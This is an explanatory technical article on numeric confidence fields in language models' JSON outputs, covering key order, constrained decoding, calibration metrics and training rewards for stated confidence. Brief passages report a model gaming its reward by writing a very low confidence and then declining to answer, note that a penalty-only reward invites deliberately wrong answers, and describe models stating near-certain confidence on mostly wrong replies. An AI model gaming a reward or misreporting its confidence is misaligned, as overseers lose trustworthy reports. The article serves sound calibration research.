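# Numeric confidence fields in structured language model outputs

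## How a confidence key is written into a JSON answer

Programs that call a large language model usually need an answer that other software can read, so developers ask for it in JSON, a text format that stores data as named keys with values. Many of them add a key for how sure the model is. Asked which river runs through Vienna, a model might return this:

```json
{"answer": "Danube", "confidence": 0.95}
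```

The second key is a *confidence field*: a key in a structured answer whose value is a number the model gives for how likely the answer is to be correct. That number, whether in a field or in ordinary prose, is the model's *stated confidence* ("verbalized confidence" in most research papers). The model writes the 0.95 as text, just as it writes "Danube", and no separate routine computes it. A program might accept every answer at 0.9 or above and send the rest to a person.

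### One token after another

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the instructions and what it has written so far. The software running the model picks one token and appends it to the text, then the process repeats. In the Vienna reply, the model writes the brace and the key `answer`, then "Danube", then the key `confidence`, and then the digits, so it computes the digits' probabilities from text that already includes "Danube".

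When the confidence key comes before the answer key, the model writes its number, such as 0.95, before the output contains an answer. The number can depend on the question, the instructions and any reasoning the model wrote before the JSON began, but not on the answer. A confidence field is a *before-answer field* if the model generates it before the answer key of the same output, and an *after-answer field* if the model generates it after. The order determines only what the number can depend on, so a model may well write its answer first and then a number that would have been the same whatever the answer was.

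Diffusion language models, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), are an exception. They need not generate text from left to right, so they may finalize parts of an answer in a different order from the order in which those parts appear.

The name of a key can affect the value a model writes after it, because the name is part of the text the model conditions on. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, kept the number, order and types of the fields fixed and changed only the wording of one key, from `steps` to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.27% to 89.08% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.50% to 48.45%. On Math500, a harder set, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Le did not test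 confidence fields, but the same mechanism applies to them, so a result found with the key `confidence` may not hold with `probability_correct` or `score`.

### What a schema guarantees

JSON Schema is a notation for describing which JSON a program will accept: the keys of an object, the type of each value, the keys that must be present. A schema for the Vienna reply could read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
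  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "string"},
    "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["answer", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A developer can paste this into the prompt and hope. *Constrained decoding* is stricter: at each step the software blocks the tokens that would break the schema. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual implementation. The software works out in advance, once per schema, which tokens may follow at each point of a valid output. During generation it looks up that set and gives every other token a score of minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$, and $V_t$ is the set of allowed tokens, the constrained probability is

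$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in V_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose that after `"confidence":` the model assigns probability 0.40 to a quotation mark (the start of a word such as "high"), 0.48 to the digit 0 and 0.12 to the digit 1. The schema requires a number, so the constraint removes the quotation mark and rescales the remaining 0.60 to 1. The digit 0 now has probability 0.48/0.60 = 0.80 and the digit 1 has 0.20. The constraint prevents a malformed reply, but it leaves the ratio between the two digits at four to one and adds no information about Vienna.

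*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) makes the same distinction, with a guarantee that covers the decoding procedure but not whether the content is correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompting alone with an enforced JSON schema in agents that take orders. gpt-oss-120b got the meaning right in 83.0% of cases with the prompt alone and 81.3% with the schema, while Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 31.3% and 30.7%. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Only Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, gained measurably from the schema, rising from 0% to 2%.

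If the schema requires a number in the confidence field, the model will produce one whether or not it has any basis for it. OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and that this can lead to hallucinations. A developer who wants the model to be able to give no number has to allow `null` as a value.

Whether a schema can limit the number's range depends on the provider. OpenAI supports `minimum` and `maximum` (though not for fine-tuned models), and so does Google, according to its *Structured outputs* guide. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide lists both as unsupported. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove the limits from the schema and write them into the field's description instead, and some check the finished reply against the original schema. Without such a check, a reply can give 95 for a field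 that the developer meant to run from 0 to 1.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when the model refuses or hits its token limit. A reply that stops early is missing its last keys, which often include the confidence field when it is placed after the answer.

### Why key order needs checking

The JSON standard treats an object as an unordered collection, so swapping the keys in the Vienna reply makes no difference to a parser. The two versions are still different texts for the model, and which one it writes depends on the provider.

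OpenAI states that the output follows the schema's key order. It also makes developers mark every field as required, so optional keys cannot affect that order.

Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) that the API now preserves the schema's key order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including through the OpenAI-compatible interface. The earlier default was alphabetical, according to old documentation quoted in a forum question, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* The blog post *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* tested this with 100 randomly generated schemas, and every output had its keys in alphabetical order. In another forum thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer wanted the model to write `reasoning` before `primary_categories` but got the opposite order until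 they renamed `reasoning` to `explanation`. Under the alphabetical rule, `answer` came before `confidence`, but `confidence` came before `label`, `result` and `total`. The name of the answer key therefore determined whether the model wrote its confidence before or after its answer, and anyone reading older Gemini results has to work out which order applied.

Anthropic puts required keys first and optional keys after them, keeping the schema's order within each group. If a schema lists `answer` and then a required `confidence` key, but the developer has made `answer` optional because some documents contain no answer, the model will write `confidence` before `answer`. Anthropic advises developers who care about the order to mark all properties as required.

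The same guide has an example that classifies customer feedback with four required keys, in this order: `category`, `confidence`, `tags` and `sentiment`. The confidence number can depend on the category but not on the tags or sentiment. A program that read it as confidence in the whole record would be applying it to two fields that the model had not yet written when it gave the number.

Key order in practice does not always match the documentation. One developer, in *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs Despite Specified Sequence in JSON*, reported replies out of schema order even with strict mode on. Another, in *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, found that the API followed the schema but that OpenAI's Playground, its browser tool for trying out prompts, sometimes rearranged the schema when saving it. Each is a single report, and the faults may since have been fixed.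 The order is easy to check by reading the raw text of a few replies before parsing them.

### How the digits are split

A number such as 0.95 is rarely a single token. The tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, treats digits differently from one model family to the next. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and the early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have one token for every number of up to three digits. Decimals follow suit. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows how a multi-digit tokenizer cuts up 2718281.828459045: groups of at most three digits, with the decimal point as a token of its own. Applied to typical confidence values, the two schemes give:

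| Value | Up to three digits per token | One digit per token |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | `95` | `9` `5` |
| 100 | `100` | `1` `0` `0` |
| 0.95 | `0` `.` `95` | `0` `.` `9` `5` |

Some tokenizers add a token for a leading space before a number. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 100 takes one token in Llama-3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which include the leading-space token.

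When 95 is a single token, the model selects a whole number in one step, and its probabilities for 90, 95 and 100 can be compared directly. When the model writes digit by digit, a first digit of 9 rules out 100, while a first digit of 1 can still lead to 1, 10, 15 or 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first token determines little more than whether the value is below 1. Finding out which other numbers were likely requires following these branches.

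### Scoring the number

The model's output contains a second source of confidence that needs no extra key. The *token probability* is the probability the model assigned to a token it generated; APIs that expose it report its logarithm, the *logprob*. A *token score* is one number for an answer, computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A common choice is the geometric mean, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$. If the model wrote "Danube" as two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.99, the product is 0.891 and the token score is its square root, 0.94. (Picking out the right tokens from a JSON value takes some care.)

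Both kinds of number can be checked for *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If the numbers are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers marked 0.8 are correct. The table gives both numbers for six hypothetical answers, four of them correct, with three standard measures at the bottom.

| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.70 | 0.98 |
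| B | yes | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| C | yes | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| D | no | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| E | yes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| F | no | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.033 | 0.278 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.223 | 0.246 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With bins 0.1 wide, all six stated confidences fall into one bin. Accuracy there is 4/6 = 0.667 and average confidence is 0.70, so ECE is 0.033. The token scores fall into two bins. Answers A to C average 0.96 and are all correct, a gap of 0.04. Answers D to F average 0.85 with one in three correct, a gap of 0.517. ECE is therefore ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.517 = 0.278. This result depends on the choice of bins, and a single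 bin for all six token scores would give 0.238.

*AUROC* is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Four correct and two wrong answers make eight pairs. The correct answer has the higher token score in every pair except E against D, so AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875. The stated confidences tie in all eight pairs, and the usual convention counts each tie as half, which gives 0.5. The formula in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense uses a strict "greater than" sign and makes no provision for ties. This matters much more for a field with few distinct values than for token scores, where it makes little difference.

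The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the stated confidences, it is (4 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7²)/6 = 1.34/6 = 0.223. For the token scores, the six squared differences add up to 1.475, so the score is 0.246.

The confidence field has a much lower ECE than the token score and a slightly better Brier score, but it cannot rank the answers because the model wrote 0.70 for all six. Any threshold on the field accepts all six answers or none, while a threshold of 0.9 on the token score accepts A, B and C, which are all correct. If the model had written 0.95 each time, the field's ECE would have risen to 0.283 and its AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

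Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated under ECE. They still consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the actual values. For software that accepts or rejects answers at a cutoff, AUROC seems more useful. A developer with some labelled examples can map inflated numbers to realistic ones or move the cutoff, but neither can separate answers that all have the same number. Real confidence fields are rarely as uniform as the one in the table, but they tend to contain only a few round values, which causes a milder version of the same problem.

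### Where the practice came from

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow its answer to an arithmetic question with a line such as "Confidence: 61%". They wanted a stated number because token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. If a model can phrase a claim in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the claim is high.

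"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes a training set of about 10,000 questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a percentage. The percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on a sample of questions of the same type, such as additions with a given number of digits. The paper acknowledges that this produces some poor labels. For example, an answer of 100 to 10 × 10 could get a low percentage because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. Because the percentage depended only on the type of question, GPT-3 could in principle have learned to predict it without taking its own answer into account, even though the percentage came after the answer.

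On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the stated percentages had a better Brier score than a token score, 0.220 against 0.374. The token score did better on multiplication and division, with 0.104 against 0.155. In a side experiment without fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues put up to 50 worked examples in the prompt and averaged the five most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single most likely percentage. This method is an early form of *digit-weighted confidence*, the average of the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities.

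Later researchers asked for the same thing in JSON instead of plain text. All four prompts described here put the number after the answer. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, prompted for an `answer` and a `confidence_score` between 0 and 100, and extracted the number with a text-search pattern. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, used the keys `Answer` and `Confidence`, and also tried a two-step version in which a second call to the model rates the finished answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a `Reasoning` key before the answer and confidence; in its example, the model judges a statement about the Sahara to be false and gives a confidence of 0.85. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence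 calibration* (2026) uses four keys, including a `confidence_analysis` between the answer and the number, where the model lists what might be wrong with its answer. On Anthropic's API, however, a property that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal.

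## What a number written before the answer can mean, and one written after it

In the Vienna reply, a confidence value that comes before "Danube" can only describe the question. At best it equals the chance that this model, with this prompt and these sampling settings, will answer the question correctly. A value that comes after "Danube" can describe that particular answer. With $q$ and $r$ for the two chances:

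$$q = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}), \qquad r = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, this answer})$$

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) trains models to give both numbers in one reply. It defines them in nearly this way, except that its $r$ also depends on the model's reasoning. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) treats $q$ as a property of the model in its current state. The same question can have a different $q$ after a model update or at another temperature.

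Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They called the probability that the model can answer a question P(IK), for "I know", and the probability that a particular answer is correct P(True). The model wrote neither number out. For P(IK), they usually trained a small classifier on top of the model. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer and read off the probability it gave to "True". They took the correct value of P(IK) to be the share of the model's repeated answers to a question that were right, and a developer could check a before-answer field the same way. An after-answer field needs checking against the one answer it came with.

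A model could get $q$ roughly right just by recognising hard questions, without any insight into its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on two models of about equal ability and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

### Why seeing the answer can only help an ideal estimator

Let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the before-answer field always equals $q$ and the after-answer field always equals $r$. The error of the first splits into two parts:

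$$C - q = (C - r) + (r - q)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over questions and answers gives

$$E[(C-q)^2] = E[(C-r)^2] + 2E[(C-r)(r-q)] + E[(r-q)^2].$$

The middle term is zero. For any given question and answer, $r - q$ is a fixed number, and $C - r$ averages to zero because $r$ is the chance that $C$ equals 1. That leaves

$$\underbrace{E[(C-q)^2]}_{\text{Brier score before}} - \underbrace{E[(C-r)^2]}_{\text{Brier score after}} = E[(r-q)^2].$$

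The right-hand side is the variance of $r$ around $q$. It can't be negative, so the ideal after-answer number never has a worse Brier score than the ideal before-answer number. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) proves this for any two sets of information where one contains the other. The difference is usually called *grouping loss*, because the coarser forecast groups cases that have different chances.

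*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) shows that the result holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best average score. Under any such rule, the two forecasts get the same average score only when they are identical.

Suppose a model gets 70% of a class of questions right but can't tell, before answering, which ones it is more likely to get right. The best before-answer value is then 0.7 for every question, with a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that the model can sort its written answers into two equal halves, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The best after-answer values are 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average 0.17. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the after-answer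 values, which is 0.2² = 0.04 because both lie 0.2 from their mean of 0.7.

| | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best values | 0.7 for all | 0.9 for half, 0.5 for half |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

ECE is zero for both fields, so it doesn't distinguish them. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss in language models' confidence scores from how much error rates vary among subgroups of answers with the same score. A developer with enough labelled replies could do the same for a before-answer field, for instance by comparing the error rates of short and long answers with the same score.

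The gain is at most $q(1-q)$, which the after-answer field reaches if it is always 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This maximum is 0.21 at $q = 0.7$ but only about 0.02 at $q = 0.98$, so the field's position can make little difference to the Brier score on questions that a model nearly always gets right.

"Ideal" here means ideal given what the model can work out about the question and answer. If it meant ideal given the question and answer themselves, $r$ would always be 0 or 1, because together they determine whether the answer is correct. The same definition applies to a model that runs at temperature 0 and gives the same answer every time. The question then fixes the answer in principle, so an estimator with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from seeing the answer. But a model that hasn't yet generated the answer may not be able to work out what it will be, so it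 can still learn something from the written answer.

### Where real models can lose the advantage

The proof doesn't cover a number that differs from $r$. If the model writes 0.7 after every answer in the example, its Brier score stays at 0.21.

A number written after the answer can also be too high. Suppose the model distinguishes the two halves of the answers but writes 1.0 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The Brier score becomes 0.17 + ½(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.22, slightly worse than writing 0.7 before every answer. AUROC is still 0.74, so mapping the values back to 0.9 and 0.5 would recover the whole gain.

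Models seem to report higher confidence in answers that appear to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in plain-text chats. They put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. Confidence averaged 18.1 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn, and the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11.2 points.

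In that experiment the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model hadn't chosen. The wording also differed slightly ("your answer" against "the answer"). Both conditions included an answer, so the result concerns who appears to have written it and doesn't compare a number before the answer with one after it. The result still matters for JSON, where a confidence field placed after the answer always follows text in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as user input, which requires a second call.

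*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports experiments that gave models advice after a first answer and then measured their confidence again, with the first answer either visible or hidden. The models showed a choice-supportive bias, which raised their confidence in the first answer and made them stick to it despite contrary evidence.

A confidence number written before the answer could influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. Once the model has written 0.3, that number is part of the text from which it generates the answer, and a low number could lead to a more guarded answer or to none. Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a model first on accuracy and then on confidence alone. Given a simple vector problem, the model wrote 0.003 and then wrote that more information was needed, which made the low number accurate.

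How much this happens without such training is unclear. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reran its eight tasks without asking for confidence and found no change in accuracy, although the internal probabilities of base models (those without instruction training) shifted modestly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) altered models' activations, the internal values computed for each token, to raise or lower stated confidence. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, stronger alterations reduced accuracy more. Altering the activations may have affected the answer directly, so the result can't show that a written number has the same effect.

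### When hidden reasoning comes before the JSON

Many current models reason at length before their visible reply, and the program that receives the JSON often doesn't receive the reasoning. Even if the confidence field comes first in the object, the model writes it after reasoning. If the model worked out "Danube" while reasoning, it already has an answer in its context when it writes the confidence number.

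The variance argument extends to this case. Let $s = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, reasoning})$. Since the reasoning comes between the question and the final answer, the total gain divides in two:

$$E[(r-q)^2] = E[(s-q)^2] + E[(r-s)^2]$$

Here $r$ also takes the reasoning into account, as it does for Finlay and colleagues. If the reasoning always ends with the answer that will go into the JSON, then $s = r$ and the second term is zero. In the worked example, the whole gain of 0.04 would then be available before the model writes the opening brace. If the reasoning leaves two candidates open, some of the gain is available only after the model fills in the answer key.

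This suggests that moving the field should matter less in a model with hidden reasoning than in one that answers at once. That is an inference, and the nearest test measured accuracy rather than calibration. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that solves British cryptic crosswords with several models, and compares versions of the JSON format requested in its prompt on 463 clues. The standard version had an explanation, a draft answer, a confidence rating and a final answer, in that order. Another version dropped the draft and put the answer and confidence first. On clues that each model completed under both versions, accuracy with the answer first was 0.66 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 points higher for Claude Fable 5, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

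Chatterjee also removed the draft and the confidence rating. Gemini gave the same final answer as before on 98.4% of the clues it completed both times, and Claude on 95.9%. Repeating an identical prompt gave 99.7% agreement for Gemini and 96.7% for Claude, so most of the changes were ordinary variation, at least for Claude. Chatterjee considers the key-order results consistent with the models solving the clues mainly in their hidden reasoning. Neither test shows whether the confidence values became more or less valid.

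The requested keys can still affect the reasoning, because the model reads the instructions before it reasons. When Chatterjee asked for only an answer and a confidence level, Gemini hit its time limit less often, but its accuracy on completed answers fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Some of that drop may come from harder clues that it previously failed to finish.

Even a model that doesn't reason first may lean towards an answer before writing anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can read a model's final answer from its activations before any written reasoning begins. This doesn't change the definition of $q$. The activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so the leaning is part of what the model can tell from the question. Reasoning is different because the model samples each token of it, and each one can add something that the prompt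 didn't determine.

A model may also lean towards one answer and then give another. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and used a second model to interpret its activations from just before it committed to an answer. The interpretation was "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, including five of the six that went on to say "drive". This is only suggestive, because it comes from one question and one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that the answer is always fixed before the model writes the first key.

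To get something close to $q$ from a reasoning model, a developer has to elicit the number before the reasoning. Finlay and colleagues place it there in their training format. A developer using an API could make a separate call that asks only for the number, with reasoning switched off if the provider allows it. With reasoning on, the model may solve the problem before rating its chances. If the later call for the answer uses reasoning, the model has to predict how well it will do with reasoning.

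### Routing a question and accepting an answer

A program choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one needs $q$, because no answer exists yet when it chooses. $q$ also arrives early. In Li and colleagues' experiments it took about 10 tokens, while a model trained to answer first needed an average of 122 to 840, depending on the type of task. A before-answer field in JSON saves those tokens only if the program reads the reply as it arrives and cancels the rest. If the model produces hidden reasoning first, most of the tokens have already been generated by the time the number appears.

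A program needs $r$ to decide whether to accept a finished answer. It also needs $r$ to choose the best of several replies to the same question, because $q$ is the same for all of them.

Suppose that in the worked example a human check costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong answer costs 4. Accepting an answer then has a lower expected cost than checking it if its chance of being right is above 0.75. If the model reports 0.7 for every answer, the program sends all 100 to a person, at a cost of 100. If it reports 0.9 for half the answers and 0.5 for the rest, the program accepts 50, of which five are wrong, and sends the other 50 for checking, at a cost of 20 + 50 = 70. If a wrong answer cost 20 units, the cutoff would be 0.95 and the program would check everything in both cases, so the better Brier score would save nothing.

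These savings depend on the field staying close to $r$, which it may not do. For Darmok, Chatterjee reran 200 Gemini calls that had hit a 90-second limit, this time with a 180-second limit. Only 21 of the 55 replies that took longer than 90 seconds were correct, yet the median stated confidence across the 55 was 99 out of 100. Darmok therefore kept the 90-second limit for Gemini, since even a confidence cutoff of 99 would have let at least half of those replies through.

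## Experiments that ask for confidence before and after the answer

The simplest test is to ask a model for its confidence before and after it answers and compare the two numbers. Kale (2026) did this in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

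Each question took three prompts, all in plain text rather than JSON. The first told the model to think briefly about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and what might go wrong, without solving it, and then to write a line such as "Confidence: 70%". The second asked for the answer. The third told the model that it had already answered and asked for the probability that its answer was correct.

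On mathematics, the closed models' average ECE was 0.29 when they gave their confidence before the answer and 0.21 when they gave it after. Their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77, while the open models' AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
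| | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models (average) | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| | Maths | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Claude accounts for most of the closed models' gain in AUROC on mathematics. The AUROC of its confidence scores was no better than chance before it solved the problems and 0.79 afterwards, while GPT-5.4's rose by only 0.03. Kale suggests that long reasoning reveals information that the question alone doesn't provide. That fits Claude's result but doesn't explain why the other six models gained so little.

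On logic, the closed models ranked their answers better when Kale asked for confidence before the answer, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against 0.70 after it. This difference also comes from Claude, whose AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70, a drop not much larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.05 to 0.06). Most of the gains in the table are no larger than that either, but their consistency is more convincing than their size. Across the seven models and three domains, AUROC was higher after the answer in 20 of 21 cases, and ECE was lower in 19.

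The ECE values themselves may not carry over to other settings. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. An overconfident model has a higher ECE on such a set than on questions it nearly always gets right.

The experiment did not test key order, because the two confidence prompts had different wording and only the first mentioned what might go wrong. The model also received the problem afresh before answering, so its first number was not part of the text that led to the answer, as it would be in a JSON object with the confidence key first. However, this separation let Kale score both numbers against the same answers.

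Kale also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct, on the open models. Using activations from after the answer instead of before it raised the probes' AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76 on facts, from 0.63 to 0.72 on logic and from 0.63 to 0.67 on mathematics. But even the pre-answer probes did better than the confidence numbers the models stated after answering (0.66, 0.59 and 0.62). The samples were not identical, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that reporting confidence badly lowers these models' AUROC more than reporting it early does.

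*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) gives evidence for asking for confidence before the answer. It introduces answer-free confidence estimation, which asks for confidence on a group of questions and then asks for the answers in a separate prompt. With GPT-4o, this method outperformed the others on 100 open-ended questions from each of two datasets. Changing the order of the questions or reducing the group to five made no substantial difference. The benefit may come from the separate prompt rather than the timing, since models seem more confident in answers that appear in their own turn.

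### One call or two

A developer who wants a confidence score after the answer can ask for both in one reply or ask for the score in a second call. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used both approaches in plain text in *Just Ask for Calibration*, and Hsu and colleagues adapted them to JSON as a one-step and a two-step prompt.

Hsu and colleagues tested both prompts on long outputs such as summaries, translations and code. Because these outputs can be partly right, they trained a small regression model to predict a quality score from Llama 3.2 11B's confidence. The average prediction error was 0.15 for both prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence from one step correlated slightly better with quality, at 0.20 against 0.16, but its correlation was higher on only 15 of the 27 quality measures.

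The largest difference was on short biographies, where the correlation was 0.68 with one step and 0.26 with two. The prompts also used different scales, a percentage in one and a value between 0 and 1 in the other. A second call doesn't seem worthwhile for this model. Neither number was very informative. The agreement between three sampled outputs correlated with quality at 0.49.

### Rewarding the number after the answer

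Training can change how well a model's stated confidence tracks whether its answers are correct. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't encourage the model to report confidence accurately. In an experiment by Finlay and colleagues, this kind of training raised a 7B model's accuracy on mathematics from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502.

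RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, adds a penalty for a bad confidence number. Damani and colleagues introduced it, and both Li and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues use it as a baseline. The model answers first and then states a confidence $s$. With $C = 1$ for a correct answer and $C = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = C - (s - C)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $r$ of being correct, the average reward is

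$$r\left[1-(1-s)^2\right] - (1-r)s^2 = r^2 - (s-r)^2.$$

The best number is therefore $s = r$, which gives an average reward of $r^2$. An answer with a 90% chance of being right averages 0.81 if the model reports 0.9, while one with a 50% chance averages 0.25 if it reports 0.5. Reporting confidence honestly and finding better answers both raise the average reward.

The first term in the reward is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, report a confidence of 0 and receive the highest possible reward.

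In the comparison by Finlay and colleagues, RLCR reduced the 7B model's ECE on mathematics from 0.208 to 0.092 and raised its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.753. For a 30B model, ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.807.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a correct answer with confidence $p$ and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. On factual questions, training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Before training, 88.6% of wrong answers had a confidence above 0.7, and afterwards 3.9% did.

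### Rewarding the number before the answer

Li and colleagues trained a before-answer number with a method they call CoCA. The model writes its confidence between two tags and then reasons and answers in ordinary text. For each question it produces $G$ complete replies. If $C_j$ is 1 when reply $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the success rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} C_j,$$

and the confidence $s_i$ in reply $i$ earns the reward $-(s_i - \hat p)^2$. The answer in that reply earns a separate reward of $C_i$.

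Suppose the model makes four attempts and three are correct, so that $\hat p = 0.75$. If its stated confidences are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the confidence rewards are −0.04, −0.0225, −0.0025 and −0.0025. CoCA compares each reward with the group average, so training makes 0.80 and 0.70 more likely and 0.95 and 0.90 less likely.

If the reply with 0.80 has the wrong answer, CoCA rewards its confidence tokens and penalises its answer tokens, because each reward applies only to its own part of the reply. When Li and colleagues applied both rewards to the whole reply instead, AUROC on programming problems fell from 0.74 to 0.52. AUROC hardly changed on mathematics or factual questions, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 49.9% to 52.8%.

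Scoring a before-answer confidence $s$ against a single attempt, as RLCR does for its after-answer confidence, would give the same ideal value as scoring it against the success rate over several attempts. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average of $(s - C)^2$ over repeated attempts is $(s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's chance of success. This average is lowest at $s = q$. The success rate is a less noisy target because it doesn't jump between 0 and 1 with each answer.

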